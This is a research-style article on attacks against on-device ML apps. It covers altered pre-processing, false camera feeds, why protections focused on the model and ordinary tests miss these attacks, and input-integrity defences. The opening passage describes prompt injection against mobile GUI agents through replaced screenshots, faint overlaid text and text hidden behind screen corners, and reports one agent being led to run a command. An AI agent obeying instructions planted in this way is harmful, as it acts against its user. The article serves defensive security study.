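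These trials measured whether the model read the altered picture. Zhang and colleagues inserted a harmless sentence or the icon of the messaging app WeChat, and counted a success when the model reported it. They did not measure how often an agent would obey a harmful instruction, which also depends on how well the model resists it. In a separate demonstration with AppAgent, they combined a replaced screenshot with two other weaknesses and got the agent to run a command on the user's computer. This single case shows that the attack is possible but does not give a success rate.

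With 20 successes in 20 trials, the true success rate under the same conditions is unlikely to be below about 86%. The researchers ran the trials on two phones in a laboratory and had to replace the models of two agents because the original ones were no longer available or had no hosted service. They describe their experiment as a test of feasibility, not of how common the problem is.

An attacker can also change what the screenshot shows without touching the file. Zhang and colleagues had an app draw text over the whole screen at an opacity of 2 to 20%. Six vision-language models read the text in at least 18 of 20 trials at every setting, although people normally do not notice it below about 5%. They also placed text behind the rounded corners of the display, where the screenshot contains pixels that the user cannot see. On a Pixel 4, the hidden part is almost 80 pixels wide near the top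 edge, which is enough for a short command. MobA was vulnerable to both methods, so sending the file directly only prevents an attacker from replacing it.

In all of these tests, the user is deceived and must already have a malicious app on the phone. The app does not have to be a copy of a known one, and the attacker does not have to modify the agent, its model or Android. But the user must also run one of these agents and enable a debugging function meant for developers, which limits the number of possible victims. The study did not test agents built into phones by their manufacturers, which work differently.

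Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could manage without the malicious app by hiding instructions in the colours of a picture and sending it through a messenger. If the agent took a screenshot while the picture was open, the model might read them. They showed that models can recognise such hidden content in prepared screenshots, but their claim that one viral picture could compromise thousands of devices goes well beyond that evidence. Messengers commonly compress pictures, and compression tends to discard fine colour detail first, so the hidden instructions might be lost.

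## Why protecting only the model is not enough

Developers can protect an on-device model in several ways. They can encrypt the file, disguise its structure, check that nobody has changed it, run part of it in an isolated area of the processor, or mark it so that they can recognise a stolen copy. None of this would have stopped the altered ML Kit apps or the false camera feeds, because those attacks leave the model alone. The argument has three premises:

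1. The result on which the app acts, y = h(f(g(x))), depends on the raw input x, the pre-processing g and the post-processing h as well as on the model f.
2. The usual protections hide f or verify it.
3. An attacker can change g or x and leave f as it was.

So all of these protections can work as designed while y is wrong. This reasoning does not establish how often that happens. A model that handled sideways pictures as well as upright ones would still give the right answer after a wrong rotation.

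A toy model with four weights shows the problem. It takes a two-by-two-pixel image, multiplies the left pixel in each row by −1 and the right one by 1, and adds the results. If the total is above 100, it reports a vertical edge.

| Picture | Upper row | Lower row | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 10, 200 | 10, 200 | 380 | edge |
| Turned by 90 degrees | 10, 10 | 200, 200 | 0 | no edge |

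Suppose the app checks the model's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The app computes the hash only from the four weights, which are the same for both pictures, so the check passes both times. It correctly confirms that the model is the developer's own, but it doesn't verify the picture.

### Encryption and obfuscation

Developers encrypt the model file to prevent theft, since the model may have cost a lot to train. But the app has to decrypt the model before running it. According to Huang and colleagues, a tool presented in *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) finds the decrypted model in the phone's memory and copies it. A thief can also make the app's own code run the model. In *DeMistify* (2024), Ren, Zuo and colleagues did this with 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps and concluded that encryption and code obfuscation were not enough to prevent it.

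An attacker who manipulates the pre-processing doesn't need to decrypt the model. The app decrypts it as usual, runs it on a sideways picture and acts on the output.

Model obfuscation disguises the model's structure and weights rather than the names in the app's code. *DynaMO* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) links some of the model's calculation steps so that the correct information emerges only when the linked steps run together. Huang and colleagues report that this reduced weight extraction from 98.76% to 52.52% but increased working memory use by 28.1%. *Model-less Is the Best Model* (2024) replaces the model file with generated program code, so there is no separate file to steal.

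However well the disguise works, the obfuscated model f° has to give the same answers as the original:

f°(z) = f(z) for every prepared input z

An obfuscated model must give the same output as the original for every input z, or the app would become less accurate. But z can also be the output g′(x) of altered pre-processing, so the obfuscated model makes exactly the same mistakes on sideways pictures as the original. Huang and colleagues point out that this requirement also limits how well obfuscation can hide a model, because the hidden parts have to come together whenever the app uses it.

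Developers who use ML Kit's face detection have little opportunity to apply either protection, since Google supplies the model.

### Hash verification and app binding

Hua, Li and Wang (2021), in *MMGuard*, present a tool that combines a hash check with app binding, which ties a model to one app so that it is useless elsewhere. The developer gives the tool a finished app and a secret, by default the app's signature. From the secret, the tool generates a long series of random-looking numbers k and subtracts them from the weights w in selected layers:

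w′ = w − k

The app package contains only the changed weights w′. Whenever the app runs the model, a modified TensorFlow library calculates k from the secret and adds it back. A thief who copies the model without the secret gets one that runs but produces poor results. In the paper's example, a stolen copy classified a picture of a table and chairs as a purse.

The hash check protects against tampering. When the app first loads the model, the library computes the file's hash and compares it with a stored value. If they differ, the model doesn't start. Hua and colleagues demonstrated this with an altered model, and the app returned no classification.

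The protection mainly costs time at start-up:

| Model | Start-up, original | Start-up, protected | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1,388 ms | 2,340 ms | 69% |
| Inception v3 | 1,131 ms | 1,830 ms | 62% |
| NASNet Mobile | 441 ms | 677 ms | 54% |
| DenseNet121 | 474 ms | 721 ms | 52% |
| MobileNet | 244 ms | 356 ms | 46% |

The average delay was 449 milliseconds. Hua and colleagues report a range of 50 to 69%, but their times for MobileNet give 46%. Once the model was running, each picture took at most 16 milliseconds (3%) longer.

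Sources differ on what share of apps the tool can protect. Hua and colleagues report 37 of 58 (64%), while Huang and colleagues, citing another 2021 paper on the same tool, give 37 of 43 (86%). That paper may have excluded apps whose models the tool could not decode, which Hua and colleagues count as failures. In both accounts, the failures come mainly from models or operations that the tool did not support, so a developer with access to the original model could probably fix many of them. Neither percentage measures how many attacks the tool would stop.

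MMGuard does not detect pre-processing manipulation. The model file is intact, so its hash matches. The library then restores the correct weights and passes on the wrongly rotated picture unchanged.

In the app binding procedure that Hua and colleagues describe, the app reads the secret k from a file prepared in advance. An altered copy of the app that still had access to this file would get the right k, and the model would work. If the library instead calculated k from the app's current signature, the model would fail in the altered copy, because the attacker has to sign that copy with a new key. Hua and colleagues recommend keeping the file in protected memory or on a server. A server could refuse to give the file to an altered app, but it would then have to check the whole app.

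An attacker could also make the app fail by replacing the secret with a wrong one. The model's hash would still match, but the library would restore the wrong weights, and the app would give bad answers without an error message, as a stolen copy does. Keeping the secret in protected memory would make this attack harder.

Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a licensing scheme that makes the model depend even more on its pre-processing. The developer trains the model on pictures in a particular visual style, and the licensed app converts each new picture to that style. A thief who doesn't know the style gets poor results. But anyone who alters the conversion step in the licensed app can make its results just as poor without changing the model.

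Checks that run inside the app have a further weakness. Huang and colleagues warn that an attacker can repackage or otherwise alter the code that enforces them. To protect published apps, Hua and colleagues had to unpack them, replace a library and repackage them. An attacker who could do the same might remove the hash check.

### Partial trusted execution and watermarking

A trusted execution environment is a part of the processor whose code and memory are isolated from the ordinary operating system. Its memory is often too small for a whole model, so many designs protect only some layers. *TensorShield* (2025) cites Serdab, which isolates the early layers, and DarkneTZ, which isolates the late ones. DarkneTZ was built to make it harder to tell whether a particular person's data was used in training. *Amulet* (2025) criticises such designs for leaving the other layers unprotected, which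 makes the designs incomplete even as a defence against theft.

If f₁ stands for the layers outside the isolated area and f₂ for those inside, the calculation becomes

y = h(f₂(f₁(g(x))))

With altered pre-processing, the isolated layers f₂ receive f₁(g′(x)) and correctly compute the answer for a sideways picture. Isolation prevents other software from reading or changing f₂, but it does not show whether the original picture was upright.

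Moving the whole model into the isolated area doesn't prevent input manipulation. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) tested a newer technology from the chip designer Arm that has enough isolated memory for complete models, including language models. According to the paper, the tested system "does not protect the source of input data". The paper recommends securing how the phone produces the input, how the input reaches the model, how the model produces the output and how the app uses that output.

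Watermarking is instead meant to prove ownership after a theft. The developer changes some weights so that the model gives particular answers to secret test inputs. If another app contains a suspiciously similar model, the developer can send it those inputs and compare the answers. Huang and colleagues report a success rate of over 80% for one such tool, although the tool reduced accuracy by up to 12.76% when labelled data was missing.

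The watermark stays in the model's weights when pre-processing is altered, but it doesn't help a user whose app has stopped finding faces. Changes to the input path can even help the thief. Huang and colleagues warn that an app could alter a stolen model's inputs or outputs in a way that preserves its ordinary answers but disrupts its responses to the secret inputs.

### What the research covers

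The surveys by Tsiatsikas and colleagues (May 2026) and Huang and colleagues (July 2026) show how much of the research on defences deals with theft. Tsiatsikas and colleagues selected 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences. The table gives the number of papers in each category.

| Threat | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | 4 | 27 |
| Exposure of private data | 2 | 10 |
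| Tampering with the model or its input path | 2 | 3 |
| Physical attacks, such as measuring the processor's timing | 2 | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 6 | 0 |
| Battery drain and other disruption | 1 | 0 |

The defence figures add up to 43, one short of the 44 defence papers. The survey gives the share that deals with theft as half in its abstract and about two thirds in its conclusion, but 27 of 44 is 61%. All three shares are far higher than in the attack papers, about a quarter of which deal with theft.

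The survey lists tampering with the pre-processing pipeline as a type of attack but doesn't mention it in any of its tables of defences. It classes the study by Sang and colleagues and five defences under "inference integrity", but the descriptions of those defences don't suggest that they would stop the attack. One, for example, deals with numbers that grow too large for their format, and another protects data sent between devices. The closest match is SecDeep, which according to Huang and colleagues also checks the integrity of preparation work done outside the isolated area, though it is unclear whether this includes resizing or rotating a picture.

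Huang and colleagues describe the defences they found as "model-centric". They list 26 in a table, where all are marked as countering theft, but only MMGuard as countering tampered models and only three obfuscation tools as countering adversarial attacks. In the text, they claim only that obfuscation hinders attackers who need to inspect the model's weights. The table could suggest that it also prevents pre-processing manipulation, because the survey classes this as an adversarial attack, but none of the listed defences is aimed at pre-processing.

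A few trusted-execution designs include part of the input path. *OFFLINE MODEL GUARD* (2020), for instance, claims to protect the user's data and the integrity of the processing algorithms as well as the model. Its aim was privacy, however, and both surveys list it as a defence against theft or data leaks.

The surveys are good evidence of where specialists in on-device models have concentrated, but they do not establish that no suitable defence exists. Huang and colleagues exclude general weaknesses of mobile apps. Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched for the general word "defence" and for terms such as "obfuscation", "model protection" and "trusted execution", but used no term for checking inputs. Both surveys could therefore omit ordinary methods of detecting an altered app, even if those methods work against altered pre-processing.

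### Objections to the argument

Checking the whole app is better than protecting only the model, because it can also detect altered pre-processing. Some apps resisted the DeepPayload attack because they checked their own signature, and the same check would detect a changed rotation value. The watermarking tool described by Huang and colleagues failed on some apps for a similar reason. But protecting the app's code doesn't protect the input. A genuine app with a valid signature can still receive a prepared video from a virtual camera.

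An attacker who can rewrite g could usually rewrite h instead. To disable face detection, the attacker could make the app report an empty list whatever the library had found. This would be at least as simple as changing the rotation, and for other functions the attacker could choose the exact answer. This weakness isn't specific to machine learning. If someone edits a calculator app to display the wrong number, protecting the arithmetic code won't help. Protecting g while leaving h open would repeat the mistake of protecting only part of the app.

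Altered pre-processing may still be harder to notice than a false output, because it can make only some answers wrong, and people may blame those on a mediocre model. Sang and colleagues report that most of the altered apps they tested failed whatever the input, so their experiments don't demonstrate this advantage. The stronger reason to treat the input separately is that an attacker can sometimes falsify x without being able to change g or h. In the Shanghai tax fraud, the group supplied false videos to a government system whose servers it did not control.

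Hiding a model does make some attacks on its input harder. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe REOM, a tool that converted 92.6% of 244 on-device models into a form that supports the calculations needed to create adversarial examples. Attacks that used the converted models succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for attacks without access to the weights. Adversarial images would be much less dangerous if a developer could keep the weights secret.

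The benefit of hiding a model is probably smaller in practice, because attackers can recover hidden models or train substitutes, as Deng and colleagues did. Developers still have a reason to protect their models, particularly in apps that accept pictures from strangers. But secrecy does not prevent errors caused by a wrong rotation value.

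## Why ordinary tests miss these attacks

Ordinary testing is unlikely to catch even a simple fault like a wrong rotation value. Developers test the app they built, but the victim runs an altered copy, or the attacker gives the genuine app a false picture. Many tests also check only that an app runs, so they would pass even on the altered copy.

A test can reveal these attacks only if it runs on the altered app and checks the app's answers. Suppose a company shows its app 300 labelled photographs of faces before each release and compares the answers with the labels. If an attacker later repackages the app with a wrong rotation value, this test could detect the change, but nobody runs it on the altered copy. Now suppose a customer sends that copy to another company, whose only test opens every screen and looks for crashes. The copy passes this test because the wrong rotation value doesn't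 make the app crash.

Even that would not be enough against a false camera feed, because the app's answer is correct and the label doesn't record where the picture came from.

When developers accidentally introduce a pre-processing fault, the app they test already contains it. These faults are therefore useful evidence of how much a test can miss if it checks only that the app runs.

### The missing test oracle

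A test oracle is whatever a test uses to decide whether a result is correct. For a calculator app, the oracle is arithmetic, so a test can enter 2 + 3 and check that the app returns 5. A crash test checks only that the app doesn't crash. It works for any app, but in terms of y = h(f(g(x))), it accepts any y, correct or not. A stronger test needs the correct answer for each x. For photographs, that answer usually comes from a person who has looked at them, because apps use models for tasks that no simple rule can do, such as deciding whether a picture contains a face.

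Other parts of an app can lack an oracle too. *PropGen* (2026) generates tests that check general rules, for example that a deleted note no longer appears in the list. Its evaluation on 12 open-source Android apps could not be fully automated, because mobile apps typically have no precise specification of what they should do.

Models are also harder to test because they are sometimes wrong even when everything works. A single wrong answer, such as 6 for 2 + 3, proves that a calculator is faulty, but when a classifier with 90% accuracy mistakes a cat for a dog, the mistake may be one of the expected 10%. The tester therefore needs many labelled pictures and must decide how many errors are too many.

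Even a large set of tests can miss the connection between pre-processing and the model. *Understanding the Complexity and Its Impact on Testing in ML-Enabled Systems* (2023) examined the 461 tests of a system that interprets users' messages. Of these, 67.7% compared the output with a given correct answer, so the system did have oracles. The tests also ran 93.2% of the program's statements. But only 65 tests (14.1%) ran several components together, and they covered just 30 of the 199 places where components interact. A rotation error can arise at such a place. The app's code and the model each work as written, but the app passes the model a picture in the wrong orientation.

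### What the usual tests would detect

When a developer uploads an app to Google Play, Google usually installs it on several test devices and has a program operate it for a few minutes. According to Google's *Use a pre-launch report to identify issues*, this program types, taps and swipes while the system checks for stability, compatibility, performance and accessibility problems. An older Google help page lists crashes, frozen apps and defective libraries as examples of errors. An app whose face detector has stopped finding faces would probably pass, because an empty list of faces is a valid result.

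The test devices may have no image of a face to give the app. Developers cannot load photographs onto them in advance, although they can build a special test version that contains photographs and script the steps the program takes. A person who looked through the screenshots in the test report might notice a missing frame around a face, but that person would then be serving as the oracle, the means of judging whether the output is correct.

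By default, the devices run tests in upright orientation, which can hide an accidental rotation error, such as a mix-up of the front-camera and back-camera formulas. The report covers only uploads to Google Play, so it would not include a copy in a third-party store.

Developers can run their own tests on a phone or an emulator, which is software that imitates a phone. In *Android Instrumentation Testing in Continuous Integration*, Parsazadeh, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026) looked for such tests in 4,518 open-source Android projects that use continuous integration, a service that automatically builds and checks new versions. As of August 2025, only 481 projects (10.6%) ran these tests in continuous integration, so most had no automatic check that ran the whole app. The researchers checked their automatic classification by hand on 68 projects, and it was right for 66. Some developers may run the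 tests manually, and companies with closed-source apps may test more, so the share of all apps tested on a phone or emulator could be higher.

Unit tests, which check small pieces of code, need fewer resources. To keep them fast, developers can replace the model with a mock, a stand-in that returns a fixed answer c. The test then checks h(c) instead of h(f(g(x))). It might confirm that the app draws a frame around any face location the mock returns. Since neither g nor f affects the result, the test passes even if the real app turns every picture on its side.

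Mocks can also help find pre-processing mistakes if the test examines the prepared data. *Mock Deep Testing* (Manke, 2025) presents a tool that lets developers test data preparation without the real model, and the model without the real data. In a study with 36 participants, those who used the tool resolved 25 issues in data preparation and 38 in model design. Such a test could catch a developer's scaling error before release, but it would not run on a copy of the app that someone alters afterwards.

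Many machine-learning projects have no unit tests. In *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (2024), 954 of the systems (33%) had at least one. Where test files existed, they directly called a median of 5.6% of the machine-learning functions. *Beyond Accuracy*, which analysed 9,129 deep-learning projects, found no unit tests in 68% of those it sampled. The two results agree closely, but both come from GitHub projects and the samples may overlap. Both samples also include many projects that are not phone apps, and the figure from Parsazadeh and colleagues covers Android apps in general, so none of these figures measures how thoroughly developers test on-device models.

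Developers pay much more attention to accuracy. In the same study of model integration, 94% of the systems contained code to evaluate their models. An accuracy test has labels as its oracle, but developers often run it outside the app with the pre-processing from training, so it measures A(g), the accuracy with correct pre-processing, rather than A(g′), the accuracy that users of an altered app would get. Testing the model from an altered ML Kit app this way would give the same score as before the attack because the model has not changed.

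Malware scans look for different signs, such as known harmful code or attempts to send private data to an unknown recipient. A wrong rotation value involves neither, and the same value may be correct in another app. An app store could still recognise the altered copy by comparing it with the original, whatever the alteration does. Sang and colleagues do not report scanning their altered ML Kit apps, so their study cannot show whether a scanner would have flagged them.

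After release, Google collects measurements from phones whose users allow it. Google's *Android vitals* lists stability, performance, battery use and permission issues. The core measures are how often users experience crashes or an unresponsive app, and how long the app keeps the phone awake unnecessarily. All of these can look normal while face detection fails. An altered picture size might slow the app down, but this would affect the core measure of unresponsiveness only if the app froze. The original developer may also receive no data from a copy that has a different signature and comes from another store.

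### Faults without an error message

In *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2021) studied what goes wrong when developers put trained models into phone apps. They searched Stack Overflow and GitHub for posts up to June 2020 and, after removing unsuitable ones, kept 197 about TensorFlow Lite and 90 about Core ML, Apple's counterpart. These 287 posts described 304 faults, which the researchers manually sorted by symptom and solution.

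Of these faults, 20.1% (about 61) caused no explicit error or crash. According to Chen and colleagues, developers usually found them only through experience or extra effort. They include slow apps and models that changed unexpectedly during conversion, as well as wrong answers. The closest category to a pre-processing error is "unexpected result", which accounts for 35.5% of the 110 faults that appeared when the app ran the model (about 39 faults, or 13% of the whole sample). Developers could resolve 48.7% of these unexpected-result faults by correcting the pre-processing or post-processing.

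Some developers noticed that their app gave the same result for every input, or different results for the same input. Others found that its results differed from the original model's, which is harder to interpret because quantization can change a model's answers even when nothing is wrong. One developer got worse predictions after converting a model to TensorFlow Lite and could not tell whether quantization or a fault was responsible. The cause was a faulty conversion function in TensorFlow 1.10, and upgrading to 1.11 solved the problem.

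The 20.1% is a share of the faults in these posts, so it doesn't show how often apps fail silently. A fault could enter the sample only if someone noticed it and asked for help, which excludes the most silent ones. Chen and colleagues also explain that developers often describe problems with camera data without mentioning machine learning, so the search would have missed those posts. These omissions may make the figure too low. But when a fault produces a clear error message, developers can often fix it themselves and never post about it, which would make the figure too high. It is unclear which effect is larger. The faults are also accidental and more than six years old, although apps can still prepare a picture incorrectly.

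Qiu and colleagues report that after engineers notice a wrong result, they often take weeks or months to find its cause. They have to record intermediate results at every step they suspect and compare them with those from a reference version of the process. They often have to write this version themselves, and it can contain mistakes too.

### How many labelled pictures a test needs

Suppose an app normally recognises 90% of test pictures correctly, and the developer wants to know whether a new version does worse. The developer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the statistics handbook of the American standards institute, gives a formula for the number of pictures N:

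N ≥ ((1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₁ − p₀))²

Here p₀ is the usual error rate, 0.10, and p₁ is the error rate after the fall. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. If accuracy falls to 85%, p₁ is 0.15, and the calculation is

N ≥ ((1.645 · 0.300 + 0.842 · 0.357)/0.05)² ≈ 252.3

The developer therefore needs 253 labelled pictures. The table gives the number needed for other falls in accuracy. The last column includes a correction that NIST describes, which adds 1/(p₁ − p₀) because the formula treats the number of errors as continuous, but it is always a whole number.

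| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Pictures needed | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | about 1,470 | about 1,520 |
| 85% | 253 | 273 |
| 80% | 69 | 79 |
| 70% | 20 | 25 |
| 60% | 10 | 13 |

A small fall in accuracy is hard to detect because chance can produce a similar number of errors. With 253 pictures, the developer should expect about 25 errors at 90% accuracy and 38 at 85%, but an unchanged app could easily make 30. A fall from 90% to 60% is much easier to detect, even with 13 pictures, because the expected number of errors rises from about one to five.

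The correction matters for the smallest samples. With 10 pictures, the developer would have to wait for four errors before raising the alarm to keep false alarms from exceeding 5%. An app whose accuracy had fallen to 60% would make at least four errors only 62% of the time. With 13 pictures, the same limit would catch that fall 83% of the time and cause a false alarm 3.4% of the time.

A partial loss of accuracy is much harder to detect than near-total failure. In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, a different resizing method reduced accuracy by only 1–3%, so a developer might need to test more than a thousand pictures to notice it. Rotating the pictures by a quarter turn reduced accuracy by 21–39%, which a developer would probably notice after testing a few dozen.

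These numbers are valid only if the developer knows the 90% exactly. If that figure were an estimate from a small sample, the test would need more pictures. The numbers also depend on the test pictures passing through the same input path as a user's, because giving 10,000 pictures directly to the model would not reveal a mistake in the app's rotation code.

Repeated testing requires even more pictures per test to keep false alarms rare. A developer who tests a new version every week with a 5% risk of a false alarm per test should expect two or three false alarms a year even if accuracy never changes. If that risk were lowered to 1%, detecting a fall in accuracy to 85% would take 399 pictures instead of 253.

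### Whether the failures are really silent

A silent failure is a wrong or degraded result without a crash, an error message or a failed check. The ML Kit demonstrations fit this definition because the apps kept running. The word "silent" is misleading if it suggests that nobody notices, because face detection and selfie segmentation visibly stopped working in the two apps that Sang and colleagues showed. A user who wanted to remove the background from a selfie would notice at once, but a crash test would miss the failure.

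Users may not notice other failures either. People use a skin-cancer app because they usually cannot judge a mole themselves, so they cannot tell whether the app's prediction is right. If a drowsiness warning never sounds, the driver cannot tell whether it has failed or has had no reason to sound. Whether users notice a failure therefore depends both on how much accuracy the app has lost and on whether they can judge its answers themselves.

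Even users who notice a fault may not help the developer find it. They might blame the phone's camera or delete the app. If they complain, the developer will probably test the genuine version, where face detection works, and be unable to reproduce the problem.

Sang and colleagues do not report running any test suite on the altered apps, so the claim that their attack evades ordinary testing is an inference. The inference is well founded for crash tests, because the demonstrated apps kept running and Qiu and colleagues found that mismatched inputs cause no run-time errors. It is less certain for tests written for a particular app. For example, an interface test that opens a stored photograph and waits for a face to appear would fail on an altered copy. Some altered apps could not be installed, which any test on a device would reveal, but an attacker would have little reason to distribute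 them.

DeepPayload came closer to a direct test because it ran and scanned its altered apps, but it changed the models rather than the pre-processing. Neither of the two 2026 surveys lists a replication of the ML Kit experiment. Researchers could test part of the claim without the developers' help by running an automated interface test on the 261 altered apps and their originals and comparing the reports.

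## Checks that cover the input as well as the model

Tests before release never run on an altered copy of the app, so a check for the copy's wrong rotation value has to run on the user's phone or on a server the app contacts. Huang and colleagues describe input integrity as an "end-to-end security property". The data must be trustworthy when the app acquires it, and nothing may alter it on the way to the model. Most checks cover only one of these conditions, so a check that catches a wrong rotation can still miss a false camera feed.

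### Comparing the app with a reference pipeline

Qiu and colleagues built ML-EXray to find where an app's processing goes wrong. It compares the app with a reference pipeline, a known-good version of the pre-processing and model that runs on the same data.

The developer adds a few lines of code that record the data before and after each pre-processing step, at the model's input and output and, if necessary, after each layer. The code can also record sensor readings, such as the phone's orientation. The developer then replays the same pictures through the reference pipeline on a workstation and compares its accuracy with the app's. If the app is less accurate, the tool compares the two records stage by stage. The fault lies in the first stage that differs, because every later stage receives data that is already wrong.

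To measure the difference at a stage, the tool calculates

e = √(mean of (a − b)²) / range

where a stands for the app's values, b for the reference values, and the range is the gap between the largest and smallest value at that stage. Suppose a camera delivers a two-by-two-pixel picture on its side, and the app fails to turn it upright:

| Stage | Reference (upper row; lower row) | App (upper row; lower row) | e |
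|---|---|---|---|
| After resizing | 10, 10; 200, 200 | 10, 10; 200, 200 | 0 |
| After rotation | 10, 200; 10, 200 | 10, 10; 200, 200 | 0.71 |
| After scaling to −1 to 1 | −0.92, 0.57; −0.92, 0.57 | −0.92, −0.92; 0.57, 0.57 | 0.71 |

The scaling step works correctly but still shows a difference of 0.71, carried over from the rotation step. The developer can then test a suspected cause. For a colour error, ML-EXray swaps red and blue in the app's record and compares again. If the records now match, the colour order was wrong. The developer can test for a rotation error in the same way, by turning the recorded picture back by 90 degrees.

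Small differences inside the model are normal. In a quantized MobileNet v2 that worked properly, e stayed below 10% at every layer. In the version that gave useless answers, e jumped at the second layer, which pointed to a fault in TensorFlow Lite's fast code for that type of layer.

Routine recording adds little overhead. On a Pixel 4, it increased the time per picture from 16.7 to 19.1 milliseconds on the graphics chip and from 128.2 to 129.6 milliseconds on the main processor. Qiu and colleagues report a maximum overhead of 3 milliseconds per frame and 4 MB of memory. Each frame also takes up 0.41 KB of storage. Recording every layer takes far more time and space, 14 to 114 seconds and 44 to 478 MB depending on the model, so a developer would do it only while looking for a fault.

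The method depends on a correct reference. If the developers who write it repeat the app's wrong assumption about the input, both versions will agree. They will also agree when the camera feed is false, because both receive the same picture.

Qiu and colleagues designed ML-EXray to catch unintentional mistakes. The developer adds the recording code, chooses the pictures and reads the results. An attacker who repackages the app can delete that code, and the developer would then receive no records from the altered copy.

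### Checks inside the installed app

An app can include a few test images with known answers and run them through its own pre-processing and model, for example each time it starts. A face-detection app might include a photograph of one upright face. If someone has changed the rotation value, the library will also rotate this photograph and probably find no face. The app can then stop and warn the user.

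A few test pictures are enough, because the app doesn't have to estimate its accuracy. Each picture should give almost the same result every time, so even one changed result is suspicious. The developer has to allow for small differences because phones don't all calculate the same way. At the speeds that Qiu and colleagues measured for MobileNet v2 on a Pixel 4, five test pictures would take about 0.08 seconds on the graphics chip or 0.64 seconds on the main processor.

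The test pictures must go through the same code as the user's pictures. ML Kit uses separate code to create its input object from a bitmap, from raw bytes and from a camera image, and Sang and colleagues used a different search for each. Testing with a stored photograph that enters as a bitmap would not reveal a change that affects only camera images.

Checking size and rotation against permitted limits takes less computation because it doesn't require running the model. ML Kit's own limit accepts a rotation of 0 degrees even when the correct value is 90. A stricter check recalculates the rotation from the sensor angle and the phone's orientation, then compares it with the value in the finished input object. For example, if the sensor angle is 90 degrees and the phone is upright, a stored value of 0 fails the check.

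The app can check a frame's recorded width and height against the amount of data. Common YUV formats use 1.5 bytes per pixel, so a frame of 640 by 480 pixels takes up 460,800 bytes. If the recorded width were 600, the expected size would be only 432,000 bytes, and the app could report the mismatch. This check would miss a swap of width and height, because their product stays the same.

A size limit can also hinder attacks that use pictures whose content changes when the app shrinks them. If an app that needs 224 by 224 pixels accepts at most 448 by 448, each pixel in the shrunken picture replaces at most four original ones, so an attacker can't hide the change in a tiny fraction of the photograph. But this limit would reject most photographs from a modern phone. Averaging all the original pixels during resizing is more practical.

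Developers can also move pre-processing steps into the model file, as the developers of the object detector EfficientDet did. The app could then pass in colour values from 0 to 255, and the model's first operations would scale them. Qiu and colleagues write that this reduces the chance of pre-processing bugs, but they did not measure the benefit. A hash check such as MMGuard's would also cover these steps, because they are now in the file. Rotation is harder to move, since the correct angle depends on how the user holds the phone. The app would still have to supply that angle, and an altered app could supply a wrong one.

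The table shows how each check should respond to three changes. The entries are based on how the checks work, not on experiments with altered apps.

| Change to the app | Stored test pictures | Input limits | Pre-processing inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation of 0 instead of 90 | Probably detect it | Detect it if the app recalculates the angle | Does not help |
| Width of 600 instead of 640 in a raw frame | Probably detect it | Detect it if the app compares the size with the data | Does not help |
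| Colour values from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1 | May detect it | Do not detect it | Removes the step from the app's code |

An attacker who edits the app can defeat all of these checks. The code that evaluates a test picture is in the same package as the code that sets the rotation, so anyone who can change the rotation can usually remove the test or make it always report success. Moving the scaling step into the model does not prevent tampering, because the attacker can alter the values before the app passes them to the model. The checks still make the attack harder, especially for an automated tool that treats every app the same way.

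### Signature checks and Play Integrity

An app can compare the certificate that signed it with the developer's own. This takes hardly any time and covers every change to the package, including a new rotation value. It stopped some of the repackaged copies in the DeepPayload experiment. But this check is also part of the app's code, so an attacker who studies the app can remove it.

Attestation moves the decision to a server, and the phone sends that server signed evidence about the app and the device. Google's attestation service for Android is Play Integrity. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026), a study of how many apps use the service, explains that Play Integrity gathers evidence on the phone and sends it to Google, which returns a signed and encrypted token. The app forwards the token to the developer's server.

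According to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*, an app's server can use the API to check whether Google Play recognises the app as an unmodified version, whether the phone is a genuine certified device, and whether the user installed or paid for the app through Google Play. Developers can also request other information, such as whether another running app could capture the screen or control the phone.

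In the rotation example, Google Play does not recognise the altered copy, so the server can refuse to serve it without identifying which part of the app has changed. But Google Play's answer contains no information about the picture, so a genuine app with a false picture passes.

The developer can tie each answer to its request by including a hash of the request's contents. If the request contains a photograph of a face, the hash prevents someone from attaching the answer to a different photograph, but it does not prove that the original photograph came from the camera.

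A standard request takes a few hundred milliseconds on average, after a few seconds of preparation. A classic request, which makes a fresh assessment each time, takes a few seconds. As of September 2026, an app can make 10,000 requests a day across all its users, unless Google grants it more. Checking every frame of one person's video at 30 frames per second would use up that limit in less than six minutes. Developers therefore have to check important actions, such as opening an account, instead of every frame.

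An app that works entirely on the phone has no server to read the Play Integrity token. It could check the token itself, but an attacker could remove that check as well. MacDonald and Herwig report that apps using SafetyNet, Google's earlier attestation service, were open to this kind of bypass when developers placed parts of the check on the phone. Play Integrity therefore does little to stop someone from altering an offline drowsiness warning on his own phone. When an app does have a server, the server can withhold only what it provides, such as a login or a payment, and can't make an altered copy detect faces correctly.

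Google advises developers not to use Play Integrity as their only protection against abuse. One reason is proxying, in which an attacker obtains a valid answer on a genuine device and uses it elsewhere. Google says large-scale abusers commonly do this to supply automated programs on rooted phones and emulators. Storing answers for later use increases the risk of proxying.

The strength of the evidence depends on the Android version. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* explains that all answers from these devices now require hardware-backed signals, which rely on a key in the phone's protected hardware. On older versions, the basic test for a certified device can fall back on software evidence, which is easier to falsify.

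Play Integrity also works poorly with third-party stores, the main route for altered copies in the ML Kit study. MacDonald and Herwig note that apps from outside Google Play can use the service, but Google reports them as unrecognised and unlicensed. A developer who also distributes the genuine app through another store cannot use these two results to tell people who installed it there from people with an altered copy. Rejecting both groups would lock out legitimate customers.

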